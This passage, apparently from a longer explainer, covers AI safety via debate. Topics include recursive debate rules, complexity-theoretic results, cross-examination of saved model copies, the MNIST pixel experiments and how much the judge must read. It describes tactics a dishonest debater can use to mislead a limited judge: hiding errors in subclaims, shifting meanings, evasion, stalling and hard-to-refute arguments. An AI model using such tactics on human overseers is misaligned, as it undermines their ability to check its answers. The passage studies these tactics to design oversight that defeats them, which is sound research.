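5. When the players reach a preset depth limit, or have nothing left in dispute, the judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins this round wins the whole debate.

The rules don't specify who picks the topic in step 4. In the trials, the dishonest player picked it, an arrangement meant to make the test hard for the honest side.

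Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a dishonest player who claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are only eight. The honest player objects to the subclaim that there are five primes up to 10, and in the next round to the subclaim that two primes lie between 5 and 10. The judge then only has to check a few numbers.

Players gain much less by evading under these rules, because the verdict depends on the last disputed point and a strong argument elsewhere no longer counts. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find this unintuitive. In ordinary competitive debating, a speaker loses marks for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. Here a player only has to expose one misleading argument, but the judge may still believe the opponent's more moving argument after seeing them mislead on a minor point.

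By convention, the judge also assumes that at least one player is completely honest. Anything both players accept then counts as true, and a player caught lying loses. The assumption will sometimes be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the best strategy, as long as a judge who makes the assumption prefers honest play to every dishonest strategy more than half the time.

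### A false total for 1,024 numbers

Suppose a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 51,300, but the defender says 51,307. In each round, the defender splits the disputed part of the list in half and states a total for each half. The judge checks that the two totals add up to the disputed figure. The opponent then picks a half whose total it says is wrong.

| Round | Numbers in each half | Defender's totals | True totals | Opponent picks |
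|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 25,800 and 25,507 | 25,800 and 25,500 | Second half |
| 2 | 256 | 12,807 and 12,700 | 12,800 and 12,700 | First half |
| 3 | 128 | 6,400 and 6,407 | 6,400 and 6,400 | Second half |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 1 | 43 and 57 | 43 and 50 | Second number |

After ten rounds, a single number is in dispute. The defender says it is 57, the judge looks at the list and sees 50, and the defender loses. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, whereas adding the whole list would have taken 1,023.

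If the defender stated the true total for each half, the two would add up to 51,300 and the judge would notice the mismatch. A defender who gives a false total must therefore also give a false total for at least one half, then for at least one quarter, and so on down to a single number. If the defender split the error between the halves, say 3 in one and 4 in the other, the opponent would be right to challenge either half.

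If the opponent picks the wrong half in the first round, the defender only has to defend 25,800, which is true, and can give true totals from then on. The judge then checks a correct number, and the false claim wins.

An opponent that guesses which half contains the error will nearly always lose. If the defender keeps the whole error in one half every time, the opponent has to guess right ten times in a row, which has a probability of (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. Picking one number from the list at random would give the same odds. As with the conference schedule, the judge saves effort only because the opponent knows where the error is.

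When the total is true, the opponent's choices don't matter. An honest defender wins on every path, provided it can state each subtotal correctly.

### Why the method reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the primes below 2^*n*. Raising *n* by one doubles the range but adds only one round. With *n* = 100, the range contains about 10^30 numbers and the debate takes 100 rounds. The judge adds and subtracts along the way and tests one number for primality at the end.

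PSPACE also includes computations that use little memory but run for an enormous number of steps. The players can divide such a computation by time. The defender states what the memory contains halfway through, the opponent says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until their disagreement is about a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that many classical proofs about PSPACE use this idea.

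If *S* bits describe the complete state of the computation, there are at most 2^*S* different states. A computation without randomness that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so one that finishes takes at most 2^*S* steps. Halving 2^*S* steps *S* times leaves one step, so the debate stays short. The judge reads about *S* descriptions of *S* bits each, which a fast algorithm can do even when it can't run the computation.

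Irving and colleagues prove the general result by treating debate as a game. Let *q* be the question, let *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the players' statements in turn, and let *H* be the judge's quick check of the finished debate. The first player can force a win exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

The first player can win if it has an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, it has a further statement, and so on, until the judge says yes. With one statement and no opponent, this is the definition of NP. Each further turn allows harder questions. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, every problem in PSPACE has this form, so optimal players lead a fast judge to the right answer on any problem in the class. Debate of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can find the optimal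 play by trying the possible transcripts one at a time and reusing the same memory.

Beth Barnes, in an interview with Daniel Filan, described a debate as one path down a tree of claims. If an opponent looking for a flaw leads the judge to a claim at the bottom that turns out to be sound, that is evidence that the whole tree is sound, but only if the opponent searched well. Following one path also makes debate easier to test on people. Testing amplification on a tree of 30 questions would take 30 people who didn't know one another's context, whereas a debate takes two debaters and a judge. The judge can also have very little to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

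The players' unlimited computing power matters because the opponent has to find each false subclaim. In the list example, the opponent could find the false half by adding 512 numbers. For a computation of 2^100 steps, it might have to run the computation itself. Li and colleagues point out that finding a false subclaim can be much harder than writing the subclaims, so a dishonest player with limited computing power could get a false subclaim past an equally limited opponent.

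One response is to give up recursion and make the defender write out its full argument in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their work on prover-estimator debate, give the example of a large software change. The coder would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. In a recursive debate, the coder explains only the parts that the reviewer questions.

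### The rule that combines the answers

In the list example, the judge added the half-totals, but other claims need other rules for combining answers. Li and colleagues define an *aggregator* as a rule that takes a claim, its subclaims and a yes-or-no answer to each subclaim, and returns an answer to the claim. If all the subclaim answers are correct, the returned answer must be correct too. The players and the judge agree on the aggregator before the debate starts. The aggregator may reject a set of subclaims whose connection to the claim is too hard to verify, and the player who proposed them then loses.

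This definition extends the argument about half-totals to any claim. The rules require that the aggregator, applied to the defender's answers to the subclaims, return the defender's answer to the parent claim. If all the subclaim answers were correct, the aggregator would return the correct answer to the parent. A defender who gives a wrong answer to the parent must therefore have given a wrong answer to at least one subclaim.

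The simplest aggregator is AND, which accepts the parent claim only if every subclaim is true. It suits a proof, where one bad step ruins the conclusion. Li and colleagues also consider a majority vote. Suppose everyone agrees that a statistical assumption is acceptable if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. If the assumption is unacceptable, at most 49 papers meet that test. A defender who says that 66 do must therefore have given at least 17 false answers, while one who says that 50 do may have given only one. An opponent choosing papers at random is far more likely to find an error in the first case.

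Unlike a majority vote, the recursive rules cannot tolerate a few mistakes. A defender who is right about the assumption but wrong about one paper loses if the opponent picks that paper. Li and colleagues therefore guarantee a win only to an honest defender who can answer every question in the tree correctly, which is hard to do when the evidence consists of many separate judgments.

If each claim has *q* subclaims and the tree is *d* levels deep, it ends in *q*^*d* small questions, and the aggregator doesn't reduce that number. Three levels with 99 subclaims per claim produce 970,299 questions, so somebody has to choose which one reaches the judge.

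Irving and colleagues discuss the further complication of arguments that rest on many pieces of weak evidence. No single piece has to be right, so refuting one shouldn't be enough to win. They suggest requiring players to state how confident they are in each point, and allowing an opponent to attack a weak point only if the other player has overstated their confidence in it.

### Faults in recursive debate and their repairs

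In ordinary argument, nobody has fixed the aggregator (the rule for combining subclaims) in advance, so a dishonest player can use true subclaims to support a false conclusion. In the ice cube example, "the air bubble takes up space in the cube" and "the air escapes when the ice melts" are both true, and together they seem to imply that the water level falls. The level actually stays the same, because a floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water and the meltwater weighs the same as the ice did. If the rules only let the opponent challenge subclaims, it can't expose the error, because both subclaims are true.

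*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the repair, which adds one question to every argument: given these subclaims and answers, which answer to the main question is better? The opponent can pick this question as the topic of the next round and explain why the subclaims don't support the conclusion. In effect, this lets the players debate the aggregator, which is where the dispute belongs. The judge still has to understand the explanation, so the dispute may still be hard to settle.

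In a related change, Barnes and Christiano had the players debate which of two answers to a question was better. They did this because some statements are awkward to call true or false, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king.

Suppose a coin toss decides which player picks the next topic. A dishonest player can ask the same question each time it wins the toss, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge understands. A depth limit would end the debate, but the player could use up the rounds and leave the judge with a claim that is still too broad to check.

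Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by deducting points for recursion. At the end of each round, both players say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that player loses the points and chooses the next topic. If both will, one is chosen at random to do so. Suppose each deduction is 2 percent of the points at stake. A player who continues 20 times just to repeat the same question loses 40 percent and gains nothing, while an honest player needs to give up points only when it expects the next round to help its case. The deduction has to stay small, or players won't bother to challenge minor errors.

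Penalizing players for each round is less clearly effective against a player who always has something new and convincing to say. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* concludes that a human judge would then have no way to tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. It prefers to assume that such replies may always exist but are harder to find during training, which is weaker than assuming that they run out.

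A subclaim that makes sense within an argument may make little sense alone. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. One player says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake, and the other replies that it follows from Theorem 14.2. The judge doesn't know what most of the words in either statement mean. The players have to keep arguing until they reach a step simple enough for the judge to check, and even that step may contain unfamiliar terms.

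The 2019 rules therefore let the judge read the earlier rounds as well as the last one for context. Players could also label a passage and refer to it by number, which saved characters, and the judge could trust that the label pointed to the right text. Both measures help, but a narrow question is less useful when the judge has to read more of the earlier text to answer it. Neither measure stops a player from changing what its words mean between rounds, so the team introduced cross-examination.

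Barnes and Christiano support these repairs with reasons and examples rather than success rates, so it is unclear how much each one improved the verdicts.

### Claims that resist decomposition

All of this assumes that a claim rests on an argument people can follow one step at a time. Barnes and Christiano hoped that this would be true of much of what a model knows, even if the full argument was too long for anyone to read. This is the *factored cognition* hypothesis. Debate is suited to knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which they distinguished from knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in data.

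The team tried a question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos showed what the slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. The team stopped using questions like this because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only argument was that they had seen the thing happen.

An expert's trained intuition is a more important example. A physicist may know from long experience that one way of setting up a problem will work well and another will get messy, without being able to derive this from anything a layperson already accepts. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 percent confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. Even when such an argument exists, it can be unwieldy. Their honest arguments for two of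 the physics puzzles reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out.

Language models may have a lot of knowledge of this kind. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked on all the training data. To check that claim within a debate, the judge would have to go through the training data, and do so again each time a player appealed to another such rule.

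Irving and colleagues would let a player argue that a question cannot be settled within the debate, and would reward the player for successfully defending that position. In a long board game, for instance, a player could say that 100 moves won't decide the result and then prove it by holding out for 100 moves. This way, an honest player doesn't have to invent an argument, but the judge still doesn't benefit from an expert's correct intuition.

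## Holding players to what they have said

Even when an argument breaks down into small steps, a player can change what the words in those steps mean. After Barnes and colleagues introduced recursive rounds, dishonest players relied mainly on ambiguity to avoid being caught. Nobody can define every term precisely in 250 characters, especially when the concepts are new to the judge.

### How an ambiguous claim survives a challenge

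Suppose a player argues for a false conclusion, *Y*, by claiming that *X* is true and that *X* implies *Y*. But *X* has two possible meanings. *X*₁ is true but doesn't imply *Y*, while *X*₂ implies *Y* but is false. The player can say it meant *X*₁ if the opponent disputes *X*, and *X*₂ if the opponent disputes the inference. The debate follows only one of these challenges, so the judge hears a good answer either way. Philosophers call this the motte-and-bailey fallacy, after a type of castle whose defenders could retreat from the open yard to a fortified mound.

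A natural case came up in the 2019 trials, in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest player argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is under water. But the air no longer pushes any water aside, so the total stays the same and nothing spills. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, a larger displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement hasn't changed.

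The honest player can try to explain to the judge that the dishonest player has switched claims, since the conclusion requires the total displacement to rise and the dishonest player has defended only a rise in the ice's displacement. Barnes and colleagues found that this explanation did not work reliably, even though displacement is a fairly easy concept. They expected more trouble with unfamiliar concepts.

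Asking the player what it means isn't enough when there are more than two possible meanings. "The displacement due to the iceberg" can also refer to the volume of ice below the waterline or to the larger volume of water that the ice's weight pushes aside, and "weight" may or may not allow for the slight lift from the surrounding air. An honest player that has to settle all this in front of the judge runs out of space. The judge can't simply rule against ambiguous players either, since an honest player with 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

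### Questioning a saved copy

Cross-examination lets the honest player ask these questions outside the main debate. Barnes and colleagues set it up as follows.

1. Whenever a player writes a claim, an objection or an answer, the system saves a copy of the player as it was at that moment.
2. The opponent can later choose one of these statements and write a question about it, using at most 200 characters.
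3. The saved copy answers in at most 200 characters. It has seen nothing that happened after its statement, so it doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent has chosen to attack.
4. The opponent may ask the same question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
5. The question and answer go into the transcript in place of an argument, with a label showing which player answered.

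The judge reads only the exchanges that a player quotes, so the other questions take up none of the judge's time.

In the iceberg debate, the honest player asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copies usually answer "only the ice", the honest player attacks the inference, because water spills only if the total displacement rises. If they usually answer "the ice and the air", the honest player attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes rather than sinks. If the dishonest player then switches to the other meaning, the honest player quotes the copy's answer and the judge sees the contradiction.

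A neutral question is safer, because the question is all that the copy is given about the later debate. "Why does the displacement increase?" would reveal which claim is under attack.

A copy might also refuse to choose, or object that the question is badly framed. The honest player can rephrase the question and, if the copy remains evasive, quote its answer. A player that won't say whether a claim is true should not be able to use that claim in its argument. Barnes and colleagues call their general argument that the method works "hand-wavy" and accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

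Asking the same questions before the main debate can establish which claims both players accept. It can also reveal what a player believes when nothing is at stake. Suppose an inventor claims that a box produces unlimited free electricity. A copy of the inventor with no memory of the debate may agree that perpetual-motion machines are impossible, and the opponent can quote this. Cross-examination can expose a player that changes its story in this way, but if the inventor sincerely believes that the box is an exception, every copy may repeat the same mistake.

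### The primes example

Barnes and colleagues' debate about whether there are eight or nine primes up to 20 shows how the questions fit into the rounds. By the second round, the dispute has narrowed to the dishonest player's claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The dishonest player counts three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is correct only if "between" includes 5.

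| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | Is the count of two correct? | Do the two counts add up to the number of primes up to 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5, up to and including 10 | 7 | No | Yes, if both counts are correct |
| From 5 to 10, including both | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because 5 is in both ranges |

Without cross-examination, the dishonest player could wait for the objection before choosing what "between" means. They could say it includes 5 if the honest player disputed the count of two, or excludes 5 if the honest player pointed out that the ranges overlapped.

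The honest player therefore questions a copy before making its objection. It asks the copy to restate the phrase using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that the range covers numbers greater than 5 and no greater than 10. The honest player now knows that the count is the weak point and objects that the range contains only one prime. The judge can confirm this by checking the numbers from 6 to 10.

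If the copy had included 5 in the range, the honest player would have accepted the count and objected that the two subclaims don't add up to five primes. The dishonest player loses with either meaning, as long as it can't switch afterwards.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also removes a limit on what debate can decide in theory. The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues covers computations whose memory is small enough for the defender to write down in full at the halfway point. If the memory holds 2^100 bits, the defender can only describe it vaguely, and the ambiguity problem returns. Some memory states that fit the description may follow correctly from the start of the computation, and others may lead correctly to the claimed result, even though no single state does both. Whichever half the opponent challenges, the defender can choose a state that makes that half correct.

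With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy of the defender for a single bit, such as the contents of memory cell 4,017 after 2^50 steps. If the computation has 2^100 memory cells and runs for 2^100 steps, 200 binary digits are enough to specify any cell and step. The copy isn't told which half is in dispute, so its answer can't depend on that. Its answers to all such questions form a table far too long to write down, but the opponent can look up any entry.

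The opponent finds an error in this table and repeatedly challenges the half that contains it until a single step of the computation is in dispute. That step involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. If the defender gives the values in the table, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the defender changes a value, the opponent can question copies of the defender until one gives the original value, and then quote that answer. If each copy gives the original value at least half the time, ten questions will produce it at least once with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^10, or about 99.9 percent.

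Problems in NEXP may require exponentially long proofs. The table can hold such a proof while the judge reads only the few entries in dispute, which is the idea behind the step from PSPACE to NEXP.

Like the PSPACE result, this one assumes players with unlimited computing power. In Barnes and colleagues' sketch of the argument, the opponent also knows what the defender's copies will answer, because the players are copies of each other. A commenter on the post doubted this, arguing that two identical people racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. The reply was that the players could share their internal computations as well as their trained parameters, for instance by being one model consulted twice, but that it was more uncertain whether anything in this general direction would work.

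Most of the theoretical gain disappears when players don't have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded in December 2020 that players limited to fast computations can be trusted only on problems in a class called MA. Roughly, these are problems where a player can write out a full proof of a "yes" answer and a fast checker that makes some random choices can verify it. Cross-examination may still help such players with ambiguity, but we can't infer how much from the NEXP result.

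Using copies of one model for both sides causes another problem. A dishonest player does better if its own copies agree with one another and its opponent can't predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are identical, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they can't coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, the other team plays paper. If teammates choose at random, they often fail to match. Barnes and colleagues believe that this kind of game has no equilibrium and worry that it could make training unstable. Without an equilibrium, a proof that players are honest at every equilibrium would not show that they will be honest in practice.

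### Teams of two for human players

Researchers can't save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes. One is *backtracking*, in which the players tell each other in advance how they would answer questions about their terms. If an answer still surprises them, they return to the statement in question, settle what it means and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a player who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back.

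The other substitute uses teams of two. Say Ann and Alan are debating Bill and Bea. Alan and Bea leave the room. Ann and Bill debate and write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. In round 5, Ann asks Bill about something he wrote in round 2. She suspects that he has adapted his answer to what has happened since, so she challenges him. Bea reads the debate and the notes up to round 2 and answers the same question. Alan then reads the whole debate and both answers and guesses which one is Bea's. If he guesses correctly, Ann and Alan win.

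Barnes and colleagues had not tested these rules when they published them, and readers soon found a weakness. Alan has a 50 percent chance of being right even if he can't tell the answers apart. If Ann thinks her team has only a 20 percent chance of winning the debate, she should challenge Bill even if he has been honest. Making the team lose after a wrong guess wouldn't remove this incentive, because a 50 percent chance is still better than 20. Ann's challenge also lets Alan see the whole debate, which may help him if he has to answer questions later.

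One reader suggested allowing only yes-or-no questions. Bill and Bea would each answer, and Ann's team would win if their answers differed. This removes Alan's guess, but Bill and Bea could agree to say yes to everything. Ann could then word her question so that a yes supported her own case, or the rules could reverse the wording at random for either Bill or Bea.

Another reader objected that yes-or-no questions would catch less trickery. In a guessing game, a player who claims to have thought of a word can keep changing it, as long as each new word fits the answers so far. If a partner has to read the player's notes and name the word, the player has to write one down and keep to it. A yes-or-no question such as "Is there a word in the notes?" is easier to evade, because the player could instead write an instruction for the partner to pretend that there is.

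Barnes and Christiano's later version drops the guess. The absent teammate reads the debate up to the original statement and then answers the questions directly, which gives players a reason to write clear notes. A teammate who can predict how the debate went might still choose the convenient meaning. The reader who raised this problem preferred to have the original player answer as soon as the opponent suspects an ambiguity. But that player knows the current line of attack, so the opponent may have to abandon it and start again on the other claim.

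### Copies of a language model

With a language model, saving a copy only means removing the later messages from its input. But models usually choose their words partly at random, so two honest copies may give different answers.

The rule that lets a player pick one answer out of ten makes this worse. Suppose an honest model misstates its meaning 5 percent of the time, independently in each answer. The probability of at least one wrong answer in ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, and the opponent can show the judge that answer alone. Showing all ten would be fairer, because the judge could then tell a player whose copies occasionally err from one whose copies consistently contradict what it now says. Six or more of the honest model's ten answers would be wrong only about three times in a million.

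Counting answers is less useful when the question is obscure. One reader of the 2020 post worried that a player might ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest partners would answer differently. Copies of an honest model might split five to five on such a question, just as copies of an evasive model might. The judge should ignore the split unless the argument depends on the answer, in which case the argument has a gap that the player should fill.

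The judge must also recognise when different words mean the same thing. If one copy answers "dog" and another "canine", they contradict each other only if the argument depends on the difference. Software that only compared the strings would report a contradiction every time.

Questioning copies of a player can settle what the player meant, but the original question may also be ambiguous. In their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano let players ask a *question-definer*, who knew about as much physics as the judge, about the question's wording. The question-definer saw neither the debate nor the correct answer, and so could not adjust the meaning to favour one side.

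### Writing the argument out in full

A player can also commit itself by writing everything down. In a comment on the December 2020 update, a reader proposed that both players first write detailed arguments in language the judge can understand. Each could then quote short passages from the other's text. If the honest player said that a passage was unsupported, the other would have to point to the sentences that supported it. According to the reply, this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but it works only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

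Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow both kinds of commitment in their 2023 definition of debate with cross-examination. The players and the judge may question isolated copies of either player, and the judge may read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it.

Their protocol for computations that involve chance uses the copies to make random choices. Suppose the first player says the next bit should be 1 with probability 3/4. Either player might want to influence the draw, so each asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The bit is 1 if the result is no greater than 3/4. Since neither copy knows the other's number, the draw is fair as long as at least one copy chooses at random.

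For computations without chance, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a simpler game, in which the opponent points to one wrong step in a written-out computation. In their 2026 work on the judge's time, they use "cross-examination" only for this game, which involves no copies. In both senses of the word, the player is committed before its opponent decides where to attack. Written steps can commit the player only to a computation it has time to write out, but questioning copies can also hold it to details it never wrote down.

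## Deciding how much the judge must read and decide

Once the players are committed to what they have said, the designer has to decide how much of it the judge will read. Most descriptions of these protocols mention only that the judge has limited time, which covers four separate limits: how much the judge reads, how many judgments the judge makes, how hard each judgment is, and how much computing the players do. A protocol can keep one of these low while making another impractically high.

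Suppose a model drafts a 100-page contract and a lawyer has to rule on whether clause 14 does what the client wants. The lawyer makes only one judgment, but it may require reading one paragraph, or that paragraph and ten pages of definitions, and it may take a minute or a week. The players have to pick clause 14 out of several hundred clauses.

Theorists count how many judgments the judge makes and how much the judge reads, but they usually have no measure of how hard each judgment is. The oracle model, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes it, counts any human judgment as a single step, whether it takes a lawyer a minute or a week.

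### A judge who sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures when they proposed it in 2018, because language models were then far too weak to argue. The two players saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, but the judge did not. One player named the right digit and the other a wrong one. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. The players could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It picked whichever of the two named digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

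Irving and colleagues compared this with the judge's accuracy on random pixels. They also tried a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Judge's accuracy, percent | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 48.2 | 59.4 |
| Debate, liar names no digit | 59.7 | 74.4 |
| Debate, liar names a digit first | 85.2 | 88.9 |

Making the liar commit to a digit added 25.5 points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. A liar who hasn't committed can steer towards whichever wrong digit the revealed pixels suggest.

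The judge chose between two digits in the last row and among ten in the others. To offset this seemingly unfair advantage, Irving and colleagues played each image against all nine wrong digits and counted it as a loss if any of the nine lies succeeded.

The players were close to perfect. Before each move they tried 10,000 continuations and scored the results with the judge itself, so they knew how it would react to any set of pixels. Nobody will be able to do this with a human judge. The comparison with random pixels also doesn't separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of having pixels chosen by someone who has seen the image, which should help even without an opponent. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* separates the two in a later version of the experiment, where the judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells and a lone consultant reveals as many cells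 as two debaters together.

Many of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let players reveal only pixels with ink. An honest player could have refuted the 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rule didn't allow it. The judge's accuracy therefore depended on the kind of evidence players could show as well as the amount.

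Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two players argue in ordinary language about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each player may reveal only one pixel per game. If one says a thin shape is the cat's green eye and the other says it is a blade of grass, they argue about the surrounding colours until they disagree about a particular pixel, and then one of them reveals it. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult. A protocol can therefore show the judge very little evidence but still require a lot of reading, since the judge here sees almost none of the photograph but has to follow the entire conversation.

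Players could use the same approach to debate an answer too long for the judge to read, such as a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing, by showing the judge short extracts. This works only if the judge can trust that the extracts are genuine, just as two players can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads unless someone shows the coin.

### Pointing to one wrong step

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits the judge must read, from the input and transcript combined, for an honest player to be able to force the correct verdict. The definition puts no limit on how much the players write.

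Their main tool is the game in which one player points to a wrong step in the other's written-out computation. They describe the computation as a *circuit*, a network of simple gates that each take two bits and produce one. For example, an AND gate produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose the defender claims that the circuit outputs 0.

1. The defender writes down the value of every gate.
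2. The opponent either accepts the list or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the name of the gate, the defender's value for it and the values of its two inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule.

If the true output is 1, the defender's list must contain a fault. If every gate's value followed correctly from its inputs, the list would end in 1, and the opponent could point to that output. The defender can't hide the fault by misstating the original input, because the judge reads those bits directly. If the true output is 0, an honest defender writes a correct list and the opponent has nothing to point to.

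Numbering *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits, and the judge reads three more bits to check the gate. The debate query complexity is therefore at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3.

In a circuit of a million gates, naming one gate takes 20 bits, because log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9. The judge reads those 20 bits plus 3 more, for a total of 23, while the defender has written a million. With a billion gates, the judge would still read only 33.

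The players can also move down the circuit one gate at a time, narrowing their dispute as players do in recursive debate. The judge then reads one bit for each level and one bit of the input. If the million gates form 1,000 levels, the judge reads 1,001 bits instead of 23, but the players write about 1,000 bits instead of a million.

### What the judge cannot avoid reading

The amount the judge reads can't shrink much further. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, using each one to decide where to look next, can reach fewer than 2^*ℓ* positions across all possible debates. Some questions, such as whether the input contains an odd number of ones, depend on every bit of it. To answer them, the judge must be able to reach all *n* input bits, so *ℓ* must be at least log₂ *n*, or 20 bits for a million-bit input. Letting the judge pick positions at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum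 by no more than three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also characterise the problems for which the judge's reading grows only logarithmically:

PSPACE/poly = { *f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*) }.

Here DQC(*f*) is the debate query complexity of the question *f*, and O(log *n*) means at most a fixed multiple of log *n*. The suffix "/poly" means the judge may also use a crib sheet of moderate length that is the same for all inputs of a given size. Apart from the crib sheet, these are the problems that ordinary debate can decide when the judge reads the whole transcript.

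To prove this, they treat the judge's own work as a computation. The players hold an ordinary debate, the defender writes out every step by which the judge would reach a verdict on it, and the opponent names a wrong step. If the judge's procedure takes *n*³ gates, the new judge reads only 3 log₂ *n* + 3 bits, or 63 for an input of a million bits. For an input of that size, 20 queries is the minimum when every bit matters, and the upper limit grows with the size of the circuit. The theorems therefore don't quite support the conclusion of Brown-Cohen and colleagues that about 20 queries are enough however complex the problem is.

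Nobody can yet prove that an easily computed function needs much more than the minimum. A function needs at most log₂(number of gates in its circuit) + 3 bits, so one that needed log₂ *n* + 6 bits would require a circuit with at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound proved for an explicit function of this kind is about 5*n* gates.

The proof of the PSPACE/poly result assumes players with unlimited computing power, who can find perfect moves in the original debate. The defender must also know the judge's procedure as a circuit, gate by gate, and no such description exists for a human judge. The open problems listed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues include players with limited computing power and judges whose workings are hidden.

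### Honest players with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) call a debate *doubly efficient* if both the judge and the honest player can do their parts quickly. They prove that a computation of *T* steps can be debated with the honest player's effort growing no faster than *T* log *T* and the number of human judgments staying the same however large *T* is. This holds even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

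Again one player writes out the computation and the other points to a wrong step, but now a step may be a question for a person, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. An honest defender runs the computation once and writes it out, and an honest opponent runs it once and looks for a difference. For a computation of *T* steps, honest play takes on the order of *T* log *T* basic operations, where the log *T* factor comes from tracking the machine's position in memory. For a million steps, log₂ *T* is about 20, so the total is on the order of 20 million operations.

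Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest defender, because a record that leads to a false answer must contain a false step, and rerunning the computation exposes it. The PSPACE result also covers computations far too long to rerun, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover only computations that the players can write out in full.

In another version of the theorem, the defender proposes a solution and then argues for it, so the players don't have to start with instructions. A researcher could ask whether caffeine helps students learn. The model would devise a plan for answering the question, justify each step and carry it out, and the opponent could stop it at any point. The stated effort covers defending the plan but not finding it, and finding it may be the hardest part of the work.

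### What "constant" means when people disagree

If everyone would give the same answer to every question, the constant is one, because the judge checks a single step, which contains at most one question for a person. But people disagree about some questions, such as whether a study is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat each human judgment as random, as if the judge had asked a randomly chosen person.

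Randomness lets small errors add up. If the probabilities are wrong by about 1/*T* at each of *T* steps, the error in the final answer can be large. The theorem therefore needs a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how sensitive the result may be to such errors. Let *M* be the computation, *x* its input, and *O* the oracle that stands for human judgment. *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at *O* if, for every other oracle *O*′,

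max over *x* of |P[*M*^*O*(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*^*O*′(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · max over *z* of |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*′(*z*) = 1]|,

where *z* ranges over the questions one can put to the oracle. In words, if no single answer becomes more than 1 percentage point more or less likely, the final result moves by less than *K* points.

Suppose a computation asks people 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If it reports yes with a probability equal to the share of yes answers, shifting the probability of a yes to every question by 0.1 percentage points moves the result by at most 0.1 points, so *K* is about 1. If it instead reports whether the number of yes answers is odd, changing a single answer flips the result. Giving each previously certain answer a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong lowers the chance of a correct result from 100 percent to about 57 percent, so *K* is at least 430. Brown-Cohen and colleagues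 argue that such a statistic would be almost meaningless because human answers always contain some error.

The number of human judgments grows as *K*². For any computation, *K* is at most roughly proportional to the number of steps, *T*, so in the worst case the protocol would need more judgments than the computation has steps. The protocol saves effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

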